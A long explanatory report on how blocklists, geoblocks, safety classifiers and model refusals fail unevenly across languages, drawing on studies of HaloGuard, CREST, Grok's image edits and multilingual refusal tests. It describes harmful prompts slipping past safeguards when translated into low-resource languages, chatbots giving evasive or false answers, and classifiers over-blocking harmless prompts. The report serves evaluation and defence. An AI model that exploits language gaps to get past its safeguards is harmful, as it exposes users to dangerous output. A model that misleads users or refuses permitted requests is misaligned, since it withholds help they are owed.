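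Across the eleven languages, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.91, so languages with more misses generally had fewer false alarms. The number of words the list recognised in a language largely determined whether it mainly flagged harmless sentences or missed harmful ones. Extending the list didn't solve this. When the researchers restored some very common words they had filtered out, misses in English fell from 61% to 46%, but the share of harmless sentences flagged rose from 53% to 70%.

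This is a hard test for a word list, since the hateful sentences are meant to avoid the words a list would contain. HurtLex is also a weak word list because its makers built it largely by translating an Italian source. A list written by native speakers would probably do better. The study does not test the first half of the argument, that software that recognises harmful acts would work more evenly across languages. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also concede that such software would still have to understand each language. All three disclose ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells behavioural detection.

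The argument applies less well where the harm lies in a particular string. A scam website has the same address in every language, and a leaked password has the same characters, so one blocklist entry can deal with either everywhere. The argument applies strongly to the liver summaries, because the danger was false reassurance, which people can ask for in any words.

### How a feature switch decides

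A feature switch can avoid the problem of wording altogether. If a company turns AI summaries off in Ireland, it doesn't matter whether someone in Dublin searches in English, Irish or Polish. But a switch has conditions, and these set its limits. A simplified rule for AI summaries might require all of the following:

- The user's country is on the list of launch countries.
- The language of the search is on the list of launch languages.
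- The account type has access to the feature.
- The query is not on the list of suppressed queries.

Google's published lists for AI Overviews cover the first two conditions. French is on the language list, and Belgium, Switzerland and Canada are on the country list. France is not listed by name, though an entry that reads "Eurozone" leaves its status unclear. The same French search could therefore produce a summary in Geneva and none in Lyon.

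Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can replace swear words in its captions with asterisks, but only if the user turns this on. Citizen Lab took the software apart for a follow-up report, *Engrave Condition* (2022), and found that the function takes a language code and looks up a separate list for each language.

Separate lists create a risk when a company launches a feature in a new language. Suppose a company suppresses a dangerous summary in January by adding English queries to the fourth condition, then closes the case. In June another team adds Swahili to the launch languages. The January fix still works as written, but the suppression list contains no Swahili queries, so Swahili speakers get the dangerous summary. A rule that identified the topic instead of the wording could avoid this, provided it recognised the topic in Swahili.

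This example is hypothetical and does not describe a known failure of AI Overviews, but it shows why the date of a fix matters. Google says it is gradually making AI Overviews available in more languages and regions, so a test that found no problem in a language before the feature launched in that language would need repeating afterwards.

### Grok's geoblock

In January 2026 the social media platform X based one of these boundaries on the law. Users had been asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, with prompts as simple as "remove her clothes". AI Forensics analysed over 20,000 images that Grok had generated. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and about 2% of those people appeared to be minors, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026).

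X first restricted image editing for users who did not pay, but this blocked only requests made in public replies to Grok (TechSpot, 2026). These users could still edit images on the desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the X app, and the separate Grok app had not changed.

On 14 January X announced two further measures. It said it had stopped the Grok account, for all users, from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This second measure is a geoblock, meaning it depends on location, and it applied in the UK among other places.

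The new limits also seem to have missed some of the places where people could use the tool. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images with a picture's edit button the following afternoon. Read literally, X's announcement covered the Grok account and Grok within X, but not the separate app.

Unlike a word list, a geoblock covers every language that people use in a country, as long as the software recognises the request in all of them. It also lets a company obey a national ban without imposing it elsewhere. But if the block depends on the user's location, someone in a country without such a law could still generate a fake picture of a woman in Manchester, and the British block would not protect her. Indonesia and Malaysia took the broader step of blocking Grok altogether, several days before X's announcement.

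### Apple's lists in six regions

Companies rarely let outsiders see how their blocklists differ between regions. Apple's engraving filter is a partial exception, and it works much like the word filter in front of a chatbot, though it isn't an AI product. Each regional version of Apple's online shop sent the customer's engraving text to its own address on Apple's servers, which returned an error if the text broke a rule. In May and June 2021, Citizen Lab sent 505,902 words and phrases to the addresses for the United States, Canada, Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China. Whenever the filter rejected one, the researchers removed characters from each end to find the part that triggered the rule.

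Citizen Lab found 1,105 rules across the six regions, including 1,045 blocked keywords in mainland China. These totals are a poor guide to how strict each region was, because the test phrases came mostly from the censorship lists of Chinese apps. Citizen Lab could find only the rules it happened to test, so every region probably had more.

The English and French rules came in three lists. The American English list applied in all six regions. The British list applied in Canada, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but not in the United States or Japan. The French list applied only in Canada. Canada was also the only region that blocked "NAZI", apparently because the word was on the French list and on neither of the English ones. Canada's filter also caught "N4S!", which supports this explanation because the disguise matches Apple's substitution rules for French. A slur against Asian people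 was on the British list but not the American one, so a customer could have it engraved in the United States but not in Canada.

Apple chose each region's blocklists based on the languages it associated with that region. A French speaker in Louisiana could write a French insult that the filter would have rejected in Ontario. Within a region, however, Apple applied the same keyword rules across products such as iPads and AirTags.

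In a letter to Citizen Lab, Apple (2021) wrote that it handles engraving requests regionally, with "no single global list", and that its teams assess local laws and cultural sensitivities. This reasonably explains some of the differences, such as why Apple blocked 百姓, a Japanese word for a farmer that can also mean a country bumpkin, only in Japan. It explains the difference for "NAZI" less convincingly, and Citizen Lab could not tell whether Apple had intended it.

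When Citizen Lab repeated its test in February 2022, Apple had dropped its Chinese political rules in Taiwan but kept them in Hong Kong. The rules had spread to both places from the mainland list. Apple had also added one new rule, the English word "PORN", in all six regions, including Japan and mainland China.

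## Why do safety classifiers miss more in some languages?

Word lists fail in other languages because they compare characters. A safety classifier scores the meaning of a text, so one trained mostly in English can still recognise a harmful request in Hindi. How reliably it does so depends on its training examples, how it splits words, and the threshold its developers chose.

### How developers train a classifier and set its threshold

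Developers train a safety classifier on prompts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier, often a small language model, estimates the probability that each prompt is harmful. Training adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is about 0.1 if the classifier gave a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

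*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, describes two classifiers that check prompts before they reach a chatbot. Astroware trained the smaller one in eight hours on two graphics processors, using about 1.2 million prompts in 46 languages. About 35% of the prompts are harmful. Another 48% are harmless but resemble harmful requests in topic and vocabulary, such as a question about how investigators detect arson, and the rest are everyday text. Without the harmless lookalikes, a classifier could score well by flagging any prompt with words like "accelerant".

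The developers then run the classifier on labelled prompts they kept out of training and choose the threshold score above which the product will block. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each type of harm, but not for each language.

Suppose a product receives a million prompts in each of two languages, and 0.1% of them are harmful.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 95% | 60% |
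| Harmful prompts missed, of 1,000 | 50 | 400 |
| Over-blocking rate | 1% | 3% |
| Harmless prompts blocked, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Share of blocked prompts that are harmful | 8.7% | 2.0% |

The model itself would still refuse some of the 400 missed prompts. But speakers of language B are worse off in both respects, and changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Harmful prompts are so rare that most of the people a filter blocks have done nothing wrong, even in language A.

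### Few examples, many of them translated

Labelled examples are scarce outside a few major languages. PolyGuard, a classifier that covers 17 languages, was released with a collection of 1.9 million examples. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) calls that collection the largest multilingual one to date. Developers who want to cover more languages usually machine-translate English examples.

At first, Astroware translated only the harmful examples. Non-Latin scripts therefore appeared mainly in harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It gave the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" a harm score close to 1. To correct this, Astroware translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart.

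The translations had other faults. Models sometimes refused to translate harmful prompts, and one refusal in Swahili entered the data as a harmless example because the software checked only for English refusal phrases. Repetition spoiled more than a quarter of one provider's Yoruba output. Translators also tended to turn slang into polished prose, which is not how people type. Astroware added a second model to check that translations kept the harmful intent, but in an Amharic trial it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. Astroware therefore turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so translations into some of the languages with the least data were checked less than the rest.

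Translating both sides helped, but it didn't solve the problem. The smaller HaloGuard classifier had these error rates:

| Languages | Miss rate | Over-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| European | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% |

At one point, *HaloGuard 1.0* compares these over-blocking rates with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from different test sets. English over-blocking on the same test was 22.1%, so the true gap is smaller, though still large for the last two groups.

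The two worst rows, Indic and Southeast Asian, probably cover only Hindi and Thai. Astroware describes the test as internal, but its published averages almost exactly match those obtained by weighting each group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard's public 17-language test set. Hindi is the only Indic language in that set, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one.

Astroware's figures don't fit its explanation that the classifier misses more in Indic and Southeast Asian languages because their training data had too few harmful examples. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. The share was lower for European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), yet the classifier did much better in those languages. The average Indic language also had about as much training data as the average European one, roughly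 1.3% of the total. More likely causes are poorer translations, or less Hindi and Thai in the general text the underlying language model learned from before Astroware trained it.

### Word-splitting that suits English

Language models read text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Developers usually choose the tokens by how often strings occur in a large body of text, so common English words tend to stay whole, while words from languages with less text in that body break into fragments. "Mushrooms" might be one or two tokens, and the Icelandic *sveppanna* ("of the mushrooms") three or four. The classifier then has to work out the meaning from pieces that also occur in many unrelated words.

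Bansal and Mishra see this as the reason for their classifier's weak results in Icelandic. They trained CREST on 13 languages, building on a model that had already learned from text in 100, and tested it in 11 languages they had left out of the safety training. They report F1 scores, which combine the block rate with precision, the share of blocked prompts that are really harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × block rate ÷ (precision + block rate)

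On a scale of 0 to 100, the larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 in English and 82.6 in Icelandic, the lowest of the 11 languages. The many forms of Icelandic words can't alone explain the low score, because Slovenian words also take many forms and Slovenian scored the same as English.

Word-splitting also affects how much text a classifier can check at once. HaloGuard's training limit was 1,200 tokens, which holds 800 words in a language that averages 1.5 tokens per word but 300 words in one that averages four. A product that cuts off longer prompts would leave more text unchecked in the second language. HaloGuard can instead check a long text in overlapping sections, but this takes more computing for languages with more tokens per word.

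### One threshold for many languages

A harm score of 0.8 can mean different things in different languages. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a 2024 post about its free safety classifier, says the scores now represent the probability that content breaks the rules. Developers call such scores calibrated, but they can be right on average and wrong for a particular language. Suppose 1,000 English prompts and 100 Hausa prompts all score 0.8, and 820 of the English prompts and 60 of the Hausa ones break the rules. Then 80% of all the prompts break the rules, matching the score, but only 60% of the Hausa prompts do.

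Setting a lower threshold for one language fixes the problem if the classifier scores all prompts in that language too low by a similar amount. If the classifier confuses harmful and harmless prompts, a lower threshold mostly replaces misses with over-blocking. HaloGuard seems to have this second problem in Hindi and Thai, where its rates of misses and over-blocking are both higher than in English. No single threshold could bring both rates down to the English level.

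Changing the threshold can also affect different kinds of text very differently. Qwen3Guard, from the developers of the Qwen models, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict setting blocks controversial text and its loose setting lets it through. In *SingGuard* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Ant Group, Bai, He and colleagues tested both settings on two multilingual sets of prompts. Switching from loose to strict raised the block rate from 75% to 87% on PolyGuardPrompts and from 35% to 83% on RTP-LX. The published accuracy figures imply that over-blocking rose from about 3% to 9% on PolyGuardPrompts and from about 3% to 29% on RTP-LX.

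Separate thresholds also need labelled prompts in every language. Measuring a block rate of 95% to within three percentage points takes about 200 harmful prompts, and measuring an over-blocking rate of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 harmless ones. HaloGuard's rules cover 29 areas of harm. Setting a threshold for each area in each of its 46 languages would mean 1,334 thresholds and require about 267,000 harmful prompts, around 60% as many as Astroware's whole collection contains.

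### Lower scores that are not about language

Bai and colleagues found that many classifiers' F1 scores were 15 to 35 points lower on RTP-LX than on PolyGuardPrompts. Much of this gap probably comes from different definitions of harm rather than from classifiers failing outside English, since both sets cover many languages. PolyGuardPrompts tests whether a prompt asks for something harmful, whereas RTP-LX contains toxic language. A plain insult to a chatbot is toxic but doesn't ask for anything, so HaloGuard is designed to score it near zero. Astroware left RTP-LX out of its evaluation for this reason.

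The SingGuard report also allows a fairer comparison, because much of PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of an English set, WildGuardMix. WildGuard, which was trained for English, scored 89 on the English set and 77 on PolyGuardPrompts. Qwen3Guard's strict setting and the largest SingGuard model, both multilingual, each fell only from 89 to 88. This suggests that multilingual training closes most of the average gap. The comparison isn't perfect, since PolyGuardPrompts also includes conversations originally held in other languages. One classifier, Granite Guardian, scored 11 points higher on PolyGuardPrompts than on the English set.

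F1 scores can make a gap between languages look smaller than it is. On StrongReject, one of the datasets in the CREST study, the larger CREST classifier had an F1 score of 96.4 in English and 91.3 in Hausa. Every prompt in StrongReject is harmful, so precision is 100% and the miss rates work out to about 7% and 16%. The classifier was therefore more than twice as likely to miss a harmful prompt in Hausa as in English. However, it did slightly better in Javanese than in English on this dataset.

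Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for both their training data and their main tests, so a classifier may score higher on those tests because it handles translated text well. The larger CREST classifier scored only 57 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of natively collected examples. Language alone can't explain the drop from 86, because the set also includes questions about local norms that the English training examples hardly cover.

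Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained a classifier on English and ten South Asian languages. Its F1 for prompts was 89.1 in English and averaged 87.9 in the other ten. In six related languages left out of training, it ranged from 75 in Konkani to 84 in Nepali. These results suggest that training on even translated examples in a language helps, though here too the researchers relied heavily on machine translation. Across the training languages, the classifier was also weaker on harms tied to local culture (85) than on attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules (92).

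The researchers' claim that IndicGuard never blocks safe prompts is much less secure. It is based on XSTest, a set of English prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The published percentages are consistent only if the researchers counted about one of the 450 prompts as safe, but XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. IndicGuard refused about 263 prompts, so at least 63 of those must have been safe.

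### Three ways to cover many languages

In a **translate-then-classify** design, the product translates every prompt into English and passes it to an English classifier. The company then maintains only one classifier, and any improvement to it reaches every language the translator handles. Translation adds a step before each answer, and it may well take more compute than the check itself, because the translator writes out the whole prompt while the classifier gives only a short label. This design typically fails when the translation loses the harmful meaning, for example by softening a threat or misreading slang.

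A result in the CREST study supports translating prompts into English before classifying them, although Bansal and Mishra did not set out to test this design. On IndicSafe, a set of prompts in Indic languages, the larger CREST classifier scored 81.8 on the original text and 84.9 on an English translation. WalledGuard, an English-only classifier of about the same size, scored 88.1 on the translation. But the researchers could prepare their translations in advance, whereas a live product has to translate typos and half-finished sentences in a fraction of a second.

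HaloGuard, CREST, SingGuard and IndicGuard each use **one multilingual classifier**. This design needs no translator at runtime, and training on one language can improve performance in others. Bansal and Mishra found that a classifier trained on Hindi scored 86.3 across six Indic languages and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7, but one trained on both scored 87.6. The design can also handle prompts that mix languages. The larger CREST classifier scored 92.5 on a set of such prompts, though DuoGuard, another small multilingual classifier, scored only 53.1. The typical failure is uneven quality across languages that a good average hides, as with HaloGuard in Hindi and Thai. The problem seems worse in small models. The smaller CREST classifier scored six points lower in Thai than in English, while the larger one scored less than two points lower.

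**A company can train one classifier per language or region.** Local staff can then choose the examples, set the threshold and include harms that an English collection would miss. But the company has to label data, train and test separately for each language, and do so again whenever it adds a new kind of harm. The product must also identify the language first, so a short or mixed-language prompt may go to the wrong classifier. The benefit may also be small where a related language has plenty of data. In Assamese, a classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained only on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi classifier scored 86.1 and the Sindhi one 85.6. However, Bansal and Mishra used translated examples, so these tests don't show what locally written ones could add.

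SingGuard offers a possible compromise for regional differences. It takes its rules as input with each prompt, so a company could give one classifier different instructions in different countries without retraining it. This approach is not yet dependable. When Bai and colleagues added a rule that prohibited previously acceptable content, SingGuard's most careful setting enforced it in only 57% of cases.

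On this evidence, a single multilingual classifier seems the best default, with local examples and tests added where it is weak. The argument against translating first is based more on cost and delay than on measured accuracy.

### Which languages commercial filters cover

Many companies buy their filters, and the vendor's documentation then determines what they can expect. AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI list the following coverage:

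| Filter | Languages |
|---|---|
| AWS harmful content, Standard version | 84 languages and script variants, 17 of them tuned as well as tested |
| AWS harmful content, Classic version | English, French, Spanish |
| AWS personal information | 17 |
| AWS check that answers match their sources | English, French, Spanish |
| Microsoft's main harm filters | Trained and tested in 8 |
| Microsoft's check that answers match their sources, copyright filter and standard custom categories | English |
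| OpenAI's moderation model | Tested in 40 |

AWS's language support differs even between filters in the same product. It supports Hausa, Amharic, Zulu and Hindi in Latin letters in the filter that blocks topics a customer defines, but not in the one for harmful content. A Nigerian bank could stop its chatbot from discussing investments in Hausa, yet have no supported filter for hate speech in that language.

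The version matters even more. According to AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), Classic was the default when Standard came out, and customers could switch existing guardrails to Standard. A company that set up its filter before then and never changed the setting may still have one that supports only three languages. Switching to Standard also makes the filter slightly slower.

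Microsoft's eight languages are Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Its *language support* page says the main filters can work in many others, but that "the quality might vary" and customers should do their own testing. Its sales page, *Azure AI Content Safety*, advertises support for more than 100 languages. Both statements can be true, but a customer who reads only the sales page could assume that Microsoft has tested all of those languages.

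These lists often cover fewer languages than the chatbots behind the filters. The gap is clearest for Microsoft's English-only filters and the AWS filters that support three languages. In the 2024 election tests, Microsoft's Copilot answered questions in Dutch, Greek, Polish, Romanian and Swedish, none of which is among the eight. However, the list of eight does not explain how well Copilot's election block worked, since the block worked far better in Polish than in German, which is on the list.

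OpenAI's *upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the new model did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested, with the largest gain, a factor of 6.4, in Telugu. A gain that large suggests that the old model was very poor in Telugu, and it doesn't show that the new one works as well in Telugu as in English. The moderation model is also older than the chatbots it now checks. In May 2026, OpenAI's *omni moderation latest* page still listed a version from September 2024, and by August the company's moderation guide showed developers how to use the service with GPT-6.2.

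## Does the model itself refuse when the filter misses?

When a harmful prompt gets past a filter, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to refuse such requests. These refusals come from the model's weights, which process every language, so they could protect people in languages where a blocklist or classifier fails.

How much the model's own refusals help depends on whether the model is weak in the same languages as the filter. In the earlier example of two languages with a million prompts each, the filter missed 50 harmful prompts in language A and 400 in language B. If the model refused 95% of them in both languages, about 3 prompts in language A and 20 in language B would get a harmful answer. If it refused only half in language B, 200 prompts in that language would get a harmful answer.

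### One formula for 61 configurations

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at four settings that control how much the answers vary, for a total of 61 configurations. They gave each configuration 315 prompts in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese, and repeated each prompt ten times in each language. GPT-5.2 judged whether each of the 1.9 million responses was safe. On a sample of 300, its verdicts matched those of two human raters 93–97% of the time. The share of responses judged unsafe ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

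An unsafe rate alone can't show whether a failure in Swahili comes from a careless model, a difficult prompt or the language. Zhang and colleagues separate these causes with a method from educational testing, which estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the pupils and the prompts are the questions:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

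The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A value of 0 becomes 50%, and 3 becomes 95%.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) this model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes all prompts, for all models |
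| τ | How much harder the language makes this particular prompt, for all models |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = −1 and α = 1. In English the total is 3, so the model responds safely 95% of the time. If the Swahili values are δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the total falls to 2 and the model responds safely 88% of the time, so the unsafe rate rises from 5% to 12%. Half of the drop in the total comes from this one prompt working differently in Swahili.

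Telling δ, γ and τ apart requires testing many models on many prompts. If all models do worse on Swahili prompts in general, γ is high. If only one model does, its δ is low. If most models fail on the same Swahili prompt, that prompt has a high τ. To keep the languages on one scale, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 prompts with the most similar results across languages and held their τ close to zero.

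Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, although researchers had generally expected the opposite. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did fail more in low-resource languages, with their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese. The 22 results are not fully independent, because 20 of them (all 16 Grok and all four DeepSeek configurations) probably come from only five models, each tested at four settings. The other two are Claude configurations.

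Language alone predicted safety poorly. Given a random pair of one safe and one unsafe response, the full formula identified the safe one 94% of the time. A prediction based only on language did so 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Language may still matter for a given model, because model families with opposite patterns partly cancel out in that figure.

Misunderstanding the questions explains little of why Grok seemed safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues classed 2.2% of Grok's responses as incomprehension, and correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. They also repeated the study with a second set of prompts, and 22 configurations again did worst in English, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had left it, so which models are weaker in English depends partly on the prompts.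 The researchers don't propose a mechanism for why some models do worst in English.

Some prompts were much harder in particular languages, even after the formula accounted for the model and the language. This affected 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were mostly in physical harms such as theft and weapons. A company that tests a fix with a handful of prompts on one topic could easily miss these gaps.

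### Larger gaps in other tests

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Where a model had responded safely in English, 21.9% to 44.4% of its responses to the translated request were unsafe, depending on the model. The increase in unsafe responses was greatest in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families, according to Welo Data (2026), the company where Migone works. Welo Data supplies data for training AI, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

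The gap can be far larger in a single model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed to refuse harmful prompts. The rate was 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The number of speakers doesn't explain this ranking, since Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million. But Belarusian has more text and software for language research, and it closely resembles Russian.

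Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside small open models instead of at their answers. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translated prompts. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is an arrow, r_en, that points from "harmless" towards "harmful", and earlier work had linked such arrows to refusal. They calculated a second arrow, r_L, in the same way for each African language and measured how much of the English arrow it reproduced:

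Retained share = (r_en · r_L) ÷ (r_en · r_en)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For Swahili in the model Llama, the formula gives 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or 27%. This was the only one of the 12 published model and language pairings above 10%. For direct translations, six of the 12 were slightly negative, meaning the arrows pointed a little away from each other.

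When native speakers rewrote the prompts to fit local life, the retained share usually stayed about as low. This suggests the models struggle with the language itself, not only with unfamiliar local references. But a model could still recognise harm in Hausa through some other internal pattern that the method misses, and refuse. Oppong and colleagues did not check the models' answers to see whether this happened.

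In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, put eight questions about the Iran war and Jews to the consumer chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. All four were less ready to name and reject antisemitism in Persian, according to *Lost in Translation*, the report ADL published that July. When asked in English whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini called the term an antisemitic trope, but when asked in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and military strategy.

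The ADL report gives examples but no rates. Its researchers read the Persian answers mainly in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20. The stated design, with ten runs of each question, would produce 640 responses, but the report gives the total as 800.

Part of the difference probably came from web search rather than the models' weights. The war had begun only on 28 February, so the chatbots almost certainly learned of it by searching the web. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, and its Persian answers contained none. If ChatGPT searched the web for English questions but not for Persian ones, the fix would be to change the search feature, and more safety training would not help.

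### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages, along with similar but harmless ones. They report these averages:

| Model | Unsafe rate, original English | Unsafe rate, translated | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
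| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |

Safety outside English varies by model, so testing only one can mislead. In English, Olmo was among the safest models here, but it had the highest unsafe rate after translation. Llama showed no such collapse. Not all of the difference between English and translated results is due to language, because the translated prompts also vary some details of the original request.

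The Swiss AI Initiative supported this research and also makes Apertus, but the Apertus results aren't flattering. The 70B version did worse after translation, and the newer v1.5 reached a low unsafe rate but refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. That refusal rate may be too high, because native or fluent speakers who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

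Results can differ even within one model family. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a smaller, older Llama on the same collection of harmful requests, HarmBench. It gave no unsafe responses to 75 prompts in English, but five to eight in each of five other languages. The two studies used different versions of Llama, translation software and judges, so there is no way to tell which difference reversed the result.

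Translation quality is the second possible explanation, though Zhang and colleagues found that it mattered little on average, explaining about 1% of the variation in τ. A few severe errors did distort individual results. One translation turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, so answering it wasn't a safety failure. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations they checked. The problem is probably worse in Migone's 78 low-resource languages. Migone reports that the effect of poor translation can't be separated from the ranking of language families, although the differences between models in that ranking held up in every check.

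The studies also measure different things. Migone counts only requests that a model handled safely in English. This excludes failures already present in English, but it also means the measure can't show that a model is safer in the other language. If a model responds unsafely to 22 of 100 prompts in English and 12 in Bengali, and 5 of those 12 were safe in English, the model is safer in Bengali. Yet the measure gives a failure rate of 5 ÷ 78, or 6%, because it ignores the 15 prompts that were unsafe only in English. Asking the English questions a second time would also produce a rate above zero, because models vary their answers. Neither effect is likely to account for rates as high as 44%, but they make Migone's figures hard to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues. The ranking of models also depends on the calculation, since nine of the ten changed places when Migone calculated the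 rate in three different ways.

Ivanova counts every failure to refuse, whether or not the answer would help anyone do harm. In Belarusian, Qwen failed to refuse about a quarter of the prompts, but harmful requests succeeded 16% of the time on a separate measure. Counting every unhelpful answer as safe is the opposite mistake. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that some models seemed safer in Yoruba than in English only because they understood little Yoruba. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, therefore scores safety, helpfulness and language quality separately.

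Matched harmless requests are another way to detect when a model hasn't understood a request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how often eight models used a tool to retrieve a web page for harmful and harmless requests.

| Language | Tool used, harmful requests | Tool used, harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.7% | 97.2% | 35.5 points |
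| Chinese | 68.1% | 96.0% | 28.0 points |
| Hindi | 83.1% | 96.2% | 13.1 points |

The models acted on harmless requests about equally often in all three languages, so they evidently understood Hindi well enough to use the tool. They were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Hindi. A model can still refuse after retrieving a page, so retrieval alone is not a harmful answer. But an AI agent that acts on a user's behalf has an early chance to stop when it decides whether to use a tool, and these models stopped at that point less often in Hindi.

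On this evidence, the model is a useful backup to the filter in some languages, but a company needs to test it in each language before relying on it. If the 400 prompts that the filter missed in language B reached a model that failed as often as Qwen2.5-14B did in Tajik, 368 would get through. At Qwen3.5-27B's average failure rate on translated prompts, about two would. Both numbers would probably be higher in practice, because prompts that get past a filter are likely to be harder for the model too.

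### Evasive answers in German and Zulu

A model can also avoid a question without openly refusing it. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues call this "soft moderation" and an outright refusal "hard moderation". Soft moderation includes partial answers, changes of subject, referrals to helplines and false statements. They sent 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models, using internet connections in 12 countries, and collected over 700,000 replies. Soft moderation appeared in 14.3% of replies in German contexts and 24.9% in Zulu contexts.

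This doesn't mean that Zulu speakers were better protected. Some of the queries were political or religious opinions that a chatbot could reasonably discuss, and a vague or false reply may just come from the chatbot's poor Zulu. But in a test that counts every non-answer as safe, Zulu would have scored better than German. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest incomplete training data or intentional bias as explanations, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

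The audit also doesn't isolate the models from the products around them. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the same German political statements 45% more often when the connection came from India rather than Germany. Since the model's weights don't change with the user's location, the difference suggests a cause outside them, perhaps a filter or location data passed to the model. DeepSeek allows a cleaner comparison because anyone can run it on their own computer, without the company's online filters. The local copy gave evasive replies 15% more often than the version behind DeepSeek's API, so much of the evasion must come from the model itself.

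### How far safety training travels

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful prompts with suitable refusals and adjusting its weights until it produces such refusals itself. If the model represents a harmful request in Portuguese much as it represents the same request in English, it should learn to refuse in both languages. Measurements by Oppong and colleagues suggest that the representations are often not this similar for low-resource languages, at least in small models.

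Experiments on model behaviour give mixed results even for a major European language. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) compared several remedies in English and Italian. Safety training in English alone sometimes did not improve results in Italian, and it made some models worse. Training in both languages repeatedly did worse than the other remedies. Changing the prompt, which is a deployment-side remedy, generally helped. This counts against the idea that model-side fixes always carry over better to other languages.

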